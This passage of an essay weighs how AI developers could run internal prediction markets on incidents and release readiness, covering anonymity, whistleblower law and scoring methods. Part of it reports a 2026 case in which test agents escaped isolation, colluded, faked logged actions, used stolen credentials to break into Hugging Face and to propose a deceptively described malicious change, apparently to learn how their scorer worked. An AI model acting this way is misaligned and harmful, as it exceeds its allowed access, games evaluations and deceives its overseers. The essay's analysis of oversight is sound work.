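In the example where a delay is good for investors, the delay would raise the value of the shares by 3%. Anthropic's staff as a whole would gain about $7 billion, but only the tester would risk her career. If the chance of discovery is 1%, her total payoff is $19 − $5,000 + $1,500, a loss of about $3,500. If the chance is 0.1%, she gains about $1,000.

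### How a company could hide its traders

HP gave its traders ID numbers, but anyone could follow a number through the week. The longer someone uses the same number, the more clues colleagues have to that person's identity. If trader 417 bets mostly on security tests and makes no trades for two weeks in August, a manager with the team's holiday calendar may be able to guess who it is. The company could avoid this by giving each person a new number for every question.

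An outside operator could keep traders' names from the company. It would check that each trader was an employee and report only the price. It would also have to pay the winnings itself, because a large bonus on the July payroll could reveal who had bet against the June deadline. But the operator would learn the company's secrets from the questions, and a court could order it to hand over the names.

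Hiding each person's holdings only partly protects their anonymity, because colleagues can still watch the price. If the price falls from 50% to 20% ten minutes after a meeting about test results, they will suspect someone who was in the room. The company could publish the price only once a week, so that one person's trade is mixed with everyone else's. But traders would then be slower to correct a wrong price, and a warning could reach executives up to a week late.

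All of these measures hide a trader among other people who might have made the same bet, so they fail when only a few people could have known the fact behind it. Suppose three testers have seen a bad result, and the price falls sharply the next morning. Even if the operator keeps every name secret, a manager who picks one of the three at random will be right a third of the time. The expected career cost is then about $167,000, and the company would need a possible subsidy of about $600,000 to offset it. The manager might also blame all three, which would give the other two a reason to talk their colleague out of betting.

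If 60 people had seen the result, a random guess at who had traded on it would be right only 1.7% of the time. A developer could therefore show test results to more staff before trading opens, if it is willing to risk more leaks. The operator could also make some random trades. If half of all sudden falls were random, a manager who blamed one of three testers after every fall would be wrong five times out of six. But random trades would also give executives less reason to take a fall seriously, and the company would want them to act on such warnings.

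### The case for using names

Anonymous traders cannot build a public reputation, which may be worth much more to them than the prizes. Hanson notes that traders have a stronger incentive when managers notice who wins and loses. In some company trials, losing mattered so little that the market was little more than a vote. If a good forecasting record raised the tester's chance of a promotion worth $100,000 by two percentage points, the record would be worth $2,000 to her, about a hundred times the $19.

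Executives who know the traders' names can also ask them what they have noticed and investigate anyone who seems to have manipulated the price or the outcome.

An employee can also use a visible bet to flatter the boss. With b = 100, a tester who thinks the probability is 20% could push the price from 50% up to 80% at an expected loss of only $64. If her manager sees the trade, that is a cheap way to appear loyal. Xanadu's staff, whose stakes were posted on the wall, may have felt some pressure to do this.

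As a compromise, the operator could know traders' names and publish each trader's overall score once a year, after at least 50 questions have settled. The operator would show individual trades only to investigators who had evidence of sabotage. Employees could then earn a reputation for accuracy, but could not use a single trade to show off their optimism. The scores should be published in broad bands, because colleagues might otherwise link a person's jump in the ranking to a famous incident.

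The employee will act on the risk she perceives. If the true chance of being found out is 0.1% but she thinks it is 5%, she will stay out of the market. A company that once tried to find out who sent an anonymous complaint may struggle to convince its staff that it won't try again.

### What staff at AI developers already say openly

Many employees of AI developers are willing to warn about AI in general. In July 2026, staff at several companies published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

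Some were blunt about their employers. A Google software engineer wrote under his own name that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Junior employees at those two companies who signed were agreeing with a very senior colleague, so they probably risked little by signing.

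Staff were more cautious about an earlier letter, which Google and OpenAI employees signed to support Anthropic in a dispute with the US defense secretary. About half of the more than 450 signatories withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*, compared with 24% for the July letter. The letters concerned different subjects and drew on different companies, so the support of senior executives may not explain the gap.

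Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

Coxon had already decided to leave, so his case shows little about what people who want to keep their jobs will say. The colleagues who publicly agreed with him are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the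 more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Both men contradicted the idea that the company had the problem under control, and Hubinger gave a probability. But their warnings concerned the whole industry. Neither predicted that a particular Anthropic model would fail its safety tests by June, a forecast that could have embarrassed a colleague. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so they may have had less to fear from speaking openly than staff elsewhere.

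The people who told Mills in November that unreleased models might be too unsafe to release stayed anonymous. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Their concerns are closer than the July statement to what a market on release readiness would cover, and the contrast suggests that staff are more guarded about products than about AI in general. However, unreleased models are confidential, so these sources may have been more worried about their companies' lawyers than about their own managers. An internal market would let them express the same doubts without leaking anything.

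Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an employee who thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that the firing was retaliation will be more careful about betting against the next launch.

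Staff who speak openly about general risk would therefore probably hold back somewhat on a named product, but the evidence is thin. A developer could test this by asking a random half of its staff to forecast a model's readiness under their own names and the other half to do so anonymously. If the anonymous group was clearly more pessimistic, the developer would know it needed to protect its traders.

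### Whether the law would protect a trade

Legal protection could lower the career cost. If the tester expected to recover half of her $500,000 loss in court, the company would need only half the subsidy.

The main protection written for AI employees is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, her boss or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and she must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals it. If she shows that her warning contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

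FindLaw also gives the law's narrow definitions. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the final law leaves out many jobs and circumstances.

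According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 probably protects most employees whose work relates to safety, but courts may have to decide. It does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report any violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

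SB 53 doesn't mention trades or forecasts. The tester could argue that her trade disclosed information to her managers, since they read the price to learn what staff know. The company could answer that buying No contracts reveals an opinion but no facts, and that a model can fail its safety conditions without endangering 50 people. If the trade was anonymous, she would also have to prove that her managers knew she had made it. An employee in her position seems to have a weak case.

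A bet that the company will break the law next month is even harder to protect as a report of a violation, because SB 53 covers information that a developer "has violated" its rules.

The law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and its officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter. The tester could report the fault through this channel and then trade on it. She would have a much stronger claim to protection for the report than for the trade, but anyone who saw both could more easily guess who she was.

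LawAI points out that even an employee who reports a danger is not fully protected. She may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists. But if someone reveals her name and the company punishes her, the law protects her only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with only a hunch might not meet that standard.

New York also protects private-sector employees who report a substantial danger to the public, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. Since Anthropic went public, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect its staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, but it wouldn't cover most safety warnings.

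U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August.

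Without waiting for Congress to act, a developer could promise in its employment contracts to treat every trade in the internal market as a protected report. Employees could enforce that promise in court, and it would place little burden on a company that didn't intend to punish anyone.

### Scoring answers without an outcome

If a developer holds back a model, a market on whether releasing it would cause an incident has to return everyone's stakes, so a tester who was right earns nothing. Researchers have developed ways to reward people for honest answers to questions that are never settled, by comparing their answers with other people's.

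Dražen Prelec introduced the best-known one in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave the answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People therefore do well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group expected. They also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

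Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model is ready for release. Eight say no, and each predicts that 35% will say no. The other 12 say yes, and each predicts that 20% will say no. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 25%, but the actual share is 40%, so "no" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47. "Yes" scores about −0.20 because it is less common than people predicted.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A tester who doubts the model should suspect that more colleagues share her doubts than the average person predicts. She should therefore expect "no" to be surprisingly common, so her best answer is "no". Honesty is her best strategy only if she expects the others to be honest too.

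Some evidence suggests that the method helps with embarrassing questions. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. For some respondents, the researchers promised a donation to charity that depended on this kind of score. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. However, the survey was anonymous and large enough that individual respondents would be hard to identify.

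Prelec's proof assumes a very large group, and in a small one the scoring can reward false answers. Suppose five people are answering, and everyone predicts that 5% will say the model isn't ready. If one person says so, the actual share is 20%, and she scores ln(0.20 / 0.05), or about 1.4, for her answer. If she joins the others in saying yes, she scores only 0.05, so she could gain by saying no even when she thinks the model is ready. In a group of 500, a single "no" would be 0.2% of the answers, far below the predicted 5%, and would score about −3.2. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) developed a version for groups as small as three, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, but participants can still agree on their answers in advance.

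In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) describe in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the organiser uses each person's answer and known or estimated probabilities to predict what others will say, instead of asking people to predict it themselves. Suppose two testers separately examine a model that has a 20% chance of a serious fault. Each tester will notice a problem 80% of the time if the fault is there, and 10% of the time if it isn't.

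If the first tester reports a problem, there is a 57% chance that the second has seen one too. If she reports that the model is clear, the chance is 14%. The organiser treats her report as a forecast of 57% or 14% and scores it against what her colleague reports. If she has seen a problem and her colleague is honest, her expected squared error is 0.25 if she reports it and 0.43 if she hides it. Honesty therefore gives her the better expected score, even if nobody ever finds out whether the fault was real.

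But the testers can do better by colluding. If both always report that the model is clear, each has a squared error of only 0.02, while honest testers average 0.15. They can do this without discussing it, because a tester who expects her colleague to report that the model is clear does best to report the same. In a company that wants to release the model, that may be the obvious report to expect. In a market with an observable outcome, a lone doubter can still win if she is right.

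*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, 2014) tested peer prediction with paid participants. Over repeated rounds, players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing, whereas most people who received a fixed payment instead were honest. A developer that wanted three testers' views on an unreleased model might therefore learn more by paying them a flat fee and keeping their names confidential.

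## Questions on incidents and release readiness, worked through

Anonymity and larger prizes can help only if an impartial person can later check a contract's outcome. An AI developer would most like to ask whether a serious incident will happen and whether a model is ready for release. Neither question works as worded, because people can disagree about what "serious" and "ready" mean even after the event.

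### A contract on a serious incident

A contract for the third quarter of 2026 might have read:

"Between 1 July and 28 September 2026, will an AI system run by the company enter someone else's computer system without the owner's permission, and either run its own code there or copy private data or working passwords?"

The period lasts 90 days. The contract covers only break-ins, because a definition that also included fraud and help with weapons would be hard to apply. The company could open a separate contract for each of those. The contract defines severity by what the AI system does, since the cost of a break-in can take months to work out.

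The rules would also require three people from outside the company to decide the question within 60 days after the 90-day period ends. They could read all the company's logs, and they would have to consider statements from the victim and any published investigation. A break-in during the 90 days would count even if nobody discovered it until the 60 days that followed.

The judges should be outsiders because the company has reasons to prefer a No. A Yes could become evidence in an investigation like the one in which California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But outsiders may want to stay on good terms with the company, so it should agree in advance to pay them the same fee whatever they decide and give up any right to edit their ruling.

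### How the wording would have handled the July 2026 break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

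Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder ran code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several groups of internal servers. The contract would have resolved Yes, though other reasonable-sounding contracts might not have.

| What the contract asks | Likely ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company's AI enter someone else's system and run code or copy data? | Yes | It did both |
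| Will there be a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53? | No | A state official said the attack fell below the threshold |
| Will a model cause a serious incident within 90 days of its release? | Disputed | An unreleased model did most of the work, but another model also took part |
| Will an incident force the company to withdraw a model from customers? | No | The model that OpenAI shut down had never been on sale |

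Lawyers have already worked on the legal definition of an incident, but a market that used it would have indicated to managers that nothing serious had happened. According to the law firm O’Melveny, SB 53 covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so someone who had bet on Yes could have argued that the deception provision applied. The state disagreed, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

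The judges need time, as the dates show. The break-in ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the connection on 20 July and published it the next day. If the contract had covered a period ending on 15 July and the judges had ruled on 16 July, they would have ruled No.

The model contract also has a flaw, as an earlier episode shows. OpenAI says that on 26 May, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository and a small web application on the site. Under the wording above, a trader could argue that the agents had run their own code on someone else's system without permission, although hardly anyone would call this a serious incident. The contract should therefore also require the AI to reach something that the site doesn't open to ordinary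 users. That change would exclude the May episode but still count the July break-in.

### Too few incidents to check the price

Even with perfect wording, a company would struggle to find out whether its market's prices were right. If the price of a serious incident averages 2% but the true chance is 6%, managers are underestimating the danger by a factor of three. A standard formula gives the number of settled questions they would need to notice:

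n = (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the market's 2% and p₁ is the true 6%. The value 1.645 sets a 5% risk of concluding that prices are too low when they are right, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting that they are too low when the true rate is 6%. The formula gives 116, but it is only approximate when events are this rare, and an exact calculation gives 131. The company would conclude that prices were too low if at least six of the 131 incidents happened.

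Collecting 131 results would take about 33 years if the company opened one 90-day contract at a time. Opening ten at a time would cut this to just over three years, but a single weakness in the company's security could cause several of the incidents, so the results would carry less information than 131 independent ones.

The true rate would probably also change in the meantime. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should apply SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. A price of 2% could be right in the first year and far too low in the third, and the three-year average would not show this.

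### Betting on smaller warning signs

A company could learn faster from events that happen more often. It could ask, for example, whether in the next 30 days any agent will reach the internet from a test meant to block access. If the market's forecast is 20% and the true chance is 60%, ten settled questions are enough to give the company an 80% chance of noticing the error.

There seem to be plenty of such events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Companies could also use those logs to settle the contracts.

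OpenAI had several warnings of this kind before the break-in. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server in May, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July.

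The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know how important the agents' messages were. Some employees therefore had information that their leaders lacked, which is what an internal market is meant to collect. But the people who handled the June alert evidently weren't very worried, and one of the outside investigators later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Staff who had seen every warning might still have given a break-in a low probability.

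Markets on small events also give managers only part of what they need to know. The chance of a serious incident depends on how many small ones occur and how often a small one leads to a serious one. If agents escape from a test six times a quarter and one escape in 100 leads to a serious break-in, the chance of a break-in that quarter is about 6%. If only one in 300 does, it is about 2%. A market on escapes helps forecast how many there will be, but the company can learn how often they lead to break-ins only by waiting for serious incidents.

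The count also depends on how hard the company looks for escapes. Better monitoring might double the number recorded while making the company safer. Some dangers are unrelated to escapes. A customer could use a released model to commit fraud even if the company had no trouble with that model in testing.

### Release readiness as a pair of contracts

Because readiness is a judgement, the company could ask instead what would happen if it released the model at once and what would happen if it waited:

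"If the company releases the model in June, will outside testers confirm a serious fault in it within 90 days?"

"If the company delays the release until September, will outside testers confirm a serious fault in it within 90 days of the release?"

A written list would define which faults are serious. It might include a simple way for users to get around the safeguards against biological weapons, and cases where the model takes an action its instructions forbid. The testers would spend the same number of hours on the model whether the month was June or September, because longer searches find more faults. Faults that engineers repair during the delay wouldn't count.

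If the June contract trades at 30% and the September contract at 12%, the prices suggest that a delay would reduce the risk by 18 percentage points. Managers would then have to decide whether that reduction is worth three months of lost sales. They would still judge readiness, but they could no longer disguise that judgement as a forecast.

These are conditional contracts, so the company returns the stakes on whichever release doesn't happen. A tester who thinks a June release would be dangerous can therefore bet on a fault without worrying that she'll lose her points if managers delay the model.

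Refunds also reduce the reward for being right. In an earlier example, a tester expected to make 19 points by correcting a price. If there is a 90% chance that the company will refund her, she expects to make only about 2. Traders will therefore put the least work into the option that managers seem least likely to choose, even though managers may need a good forecast before they rule it out.

There is little sign of demand for such questions so far. Schwarz notes in Asterisk that the forecasting site Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but that the people who use forecasts haven't adopted them.

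### Why the safer choice can look more dangerous

The two prices may not show the effect of releasing the model, because correlation is not causation, as Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A conditional price estimates how often faults appear in models that the company releases. Managers want to know how likely a fault is if they release *this* model, and that probability can be very different if the company releases only models that look safe.

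In the following example, half of all models have a hidden defect.

| | Chance of a serious fault if released in June | Chance if delayed until September |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a hidden defect | 60% | 20% |
| Model without one | 10% | 5% |
| Average | 35% | 12.5% |

A delay makes both kinds of model safer. But the company will run a final test after the market closes and release the model in June only if it passes. The test catches 90% of defective models and passes all the others.

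Traders know this, so they price the June contract at about 15%, because only one in 11 of the models released in June will have the defect. They price the September contract at 20%, because every delayed model will have it. These prices make a June release look safer, but if managers relied on them and skipped the final test, they would be taking a 35% risk.

Bolton Bailey showed that traders do behave this way in an experiment that Hanson describes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A landed heads 60% of the time. Coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always landed tails. The organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A day before the market closed, traders would learn which way coin B always landed.

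Coin A was the slightly better choice, but traders pushed coin B's price far above it. They could see that if coin B was the bad kind, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A, and they would get their money back. Their bets on coin B would stand only if it always landed heads.

Hanson accepts that such prices are misleading, but thinks companies can avoid the problem. It arises only when managers base a decision on information that came out after traders set the price. He suggests announcing that a decision is coming shortly before making it, and letting people who know what the managers know trade until then. If the date is uncertain, the company can run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

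This works in the example. If the company publishes the final test result and then reopens the market, the prices will be 60% for June and 20% for September after a failed test, and about 15% and 6% after a pass. In both cases, the lower September price correctly supports a delay.

A real AI developer would have to tell traders everything that might affect the decision, including confidential test results and perhaps what its lawyers think. It might be willing to tell only 20 people. The market would then be thin and might have just a day to reach the right price.

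### Letting chance decide

Another solution is for the company to commit to rolling dice before each release and letting chance decide in 5% of cases, half of them in favour of release. If the contracts count only in those cases, it doesn't matter what the final test finds. The June contract would be worth 35% and the September contract 12.5%, the true averages.

A model that had failed its final test would then have a 2.5% chance of being released anyway. In the example, releasing a defective model in June is 40 percentage points more likely to lead to a serious fault than waiting, so this raises the chance of a serious fault by one point. About once in every 40 such decisions, the company would have to knowingly release a defective model to keep its forecasts accurate. Few people would accept that if the defect could help someone build a weapon.

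Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less disruptive version, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make. An AI developer could randomly hold back 5% of the models it had approved and never release one it had rejected. If it approved four models a year, it would delay one about every five years.

A commenter asked Hanson whether the contract would have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the example it would, because the price of a September contract covering every delay would still mainly reflect models that had failed the test. If the contract covered only approved models delayed at random, its price would be about 6%. Managers could compare this with 15% for approved models released in June and see that waiting makes even approved models much safer.

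This version doesn't show how dangerous the rejected models would have been, but managers usually don't need to know that. The bigger drawback is that traders would get a refund at least 95% of the time, so the company would have to offer a subsidy at least 20 times as large to give them the same reason to trade as an ordinary market does.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A market on incidents can also penalize the people whose information is most useful. Suppose an engineer finds a fault and buys Yes until the implied probability of an incident rises from 5% to 30%. Managers notice the rise and repair the fault, so no incident occurs and she loses her bet, even though her warning was valuable.

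With the market maker from the earlier examples, if she moves the price to 30%, she expects to gain 32 points if managers ignore her and to lose 20 if they repair the fault. She therefore loses on average if she thinks the chance of a repair is above 62%. If she puts that chance at 80%, the overall risk of an incident is only 10%, so she does best to stop at 10%. Managers known for acting on warnings will therefore see weaker warnings.

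In some cases no price can be right. Suppose the risk is 30% if the fault stays and 5% if the company repairs it, and the company always repairs it when the price reaches 20%. Any price of 20% or more is then too high, because it leads to the repair, and any lower price is too low, because the fault stays. Traders would tend to hold the price just under 20%.

A partial repair can also make a good forecast look wrong temporarily. Someone who bet on 4 July that OpenAI's agents would break into another company would probably have regretted it two days later, when OpenAI had blocked the known ways out, but the agents then found another.

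Scoring forecasts without a market doesn't remove the problem. If managers prevent the incident, the engineer's forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09, while the 5% forecast of a colleague who noticed nothing has an error of only 0.0025. After a few years, the company's most useful employees could have the worst forecasting scores.

The company could refund all bets on an incident when it makes a major repair, but the engineer would then neither lose nor gain. A better contract would be on the fault itself, such as whether an independent tester will confirm this week that agents can reach the internet. The tester would settle it before any repair. But whoever writes such a contract has to know roughly where the fault is, and the company could pay that person for reporting it. A market is more useful when many people have doubts too vague for any of them to report.

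### Bets on a catastrophe

A winning bet on the worst outcomes may be worthless. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* raises the question of how markets would work if traders thought extinction or the loss of their property was fairly likely. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so even someone sure of it has no financial reason to buy.

Smaller disasters cause a milder version of the same problem. An employee may think there is a 10% chance of an incident so bad that it ruins the company. If it happens, she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will pay her. She will then buy only while the price is below about 2%, because

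price = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

Executives would see 2% and could not tell that she believed 10%.

Instead, someone who disagrees with her could pay her $90 now, and she would repay $100 later if there has been no disaster. This is a fair bet if the chance of disaster is 10%. But it is also a loan at 11% interest, so an employee who needs cash would accept it without expecting a disaster.

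A company should therefore limit its contracts to incidents it expects to survive, and ask about anything worse in a survey. Staff won't have money at stake when they answer, but the price of a contract that never pays wouldn't mean much either.

### Anonymous polls and expert panels

A company can also score employees' forecasts without a market, so they don't need to learn how to trade. In a scored anonymous poll, each employee privately states a probability, an outside operator keeps the names, and the company sees the average or the median. The operator later calculates each employee's Brier score.

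A poll is harder to manipulate than a thin market. In an earlier example, three managers among 12 traders pushed the price of an on-time launch from 30% to 62%. If those three had answered 90% in a poll and the other nine had answered 30%, the average would have been 45% and the median would have stayed at 30%.

But a poll can hide a warning. If one engineer out of 40 knows about a fault and says 30%, and everyone else says 5%, the average is only 5.6% and the median stays at 5%. In a market, she could have raised the price to 30% for about 30 points. The company could partly solve this by showing executives the highest answers along with any reasons people gave. Executives would then have to decide which worries to take seriously, and some of the reasons might reveal who wrote them.

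Yagudin and colleagues generally prefer the alternatives to internal markets. They also cite a review of experimental markets which found that prices reflect public information much better than private information. That weakens the main argument for a market, since the company wants to use it to learn what the engineer privately knows.

A structured expert panel suits questions that no event will settle. To judge release readiness, the company might choose six people and give them all the test results. Each would write down a probability and their reasons. A facilitator would circulate these without names, the group would discuss them, and each member would answer again privately. The panel could find out that two members had understood "serious fault" differently, and it could keep an unreleased model secret.

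The panel's members would face the same pressures as other staff, and it is hard to stay anonymous among six people. The company could appoint outsiders, but they have interests too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A company could publish the panel's first answers next to its final ones, so readers could see whether the discussion had made the answers more reassuring.

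### AI forecasters

AI forecasters have no careers or shares to protect, and in 2026 they became about as accurate as skilled people. In a Metaculus comparison that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

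This fits the AI systems' success in the Metaculus Cup. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he also works with a company that sells AI forecasts. A year earlier, he had written that the models couldn't compete.

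These contests mostly covered public events, where an AI system can read the news and sometimes a market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. Questions about an unreleased model have no public price to copy.

Adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. A company that averages 100 forecasts from the same model will cancel out the model's random errors but not its systematic ones.

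AI systems have a great advantage inside a company because they can read everything. No employee could have followed the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents sent each other. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion partly because language models were sorting through its security alerts. If OpenAI had given an AI forecaster the server's logs in June and asked it about the chance of a break-in, the forecaster might have noticed the agents' notes before the company's leaders did.

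### Whether a developer's own model is a neutral judge

A developer would want to use its own model to make forecasts, or even to settle its contracts, because no secrets would leave the company. But the company trained that model and could have biased it, deliberately or not, in favor of the company or other AI systems.

The investigation of the July break-in gives some reason for concern. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents. According to the report, quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the agents "had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". They ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

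A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes a footnote about a mistake by an AI analyst. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst was understating the deception on purpose. If a model like this had settled a contract on whether agents had deceived anyone, it might well have chosen No.

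This is one example, and a model from another company might have made the same mistake. A developer could test whether its model favors it by asking the model to estimate the harm in 200 descriptions of past incidents, half with the developer's name and half with a rival's, then swapping the names and asking again. If the estimates are consistently lower when the model's own developer is named as responsible, the developer shouldn't let the model judge. The developer could run the same test on incidents caused by the model's predecessors.

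An AI developer could get a second opinion without sending secrets to a competitor by running a model with freely downloadable weights on its own computers. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the attack. The developer could ask people to rule wherever the two models disagreed.

It could also open a staff market at the AI forecaster's probability. The subsidy would then pay staff only for improving on the AI's forecast. If the forecaster puts the chance of a break-in at 3% and staff raise the price to 15%, managers will know that staff are worried about something the forecaster missed or underrated.
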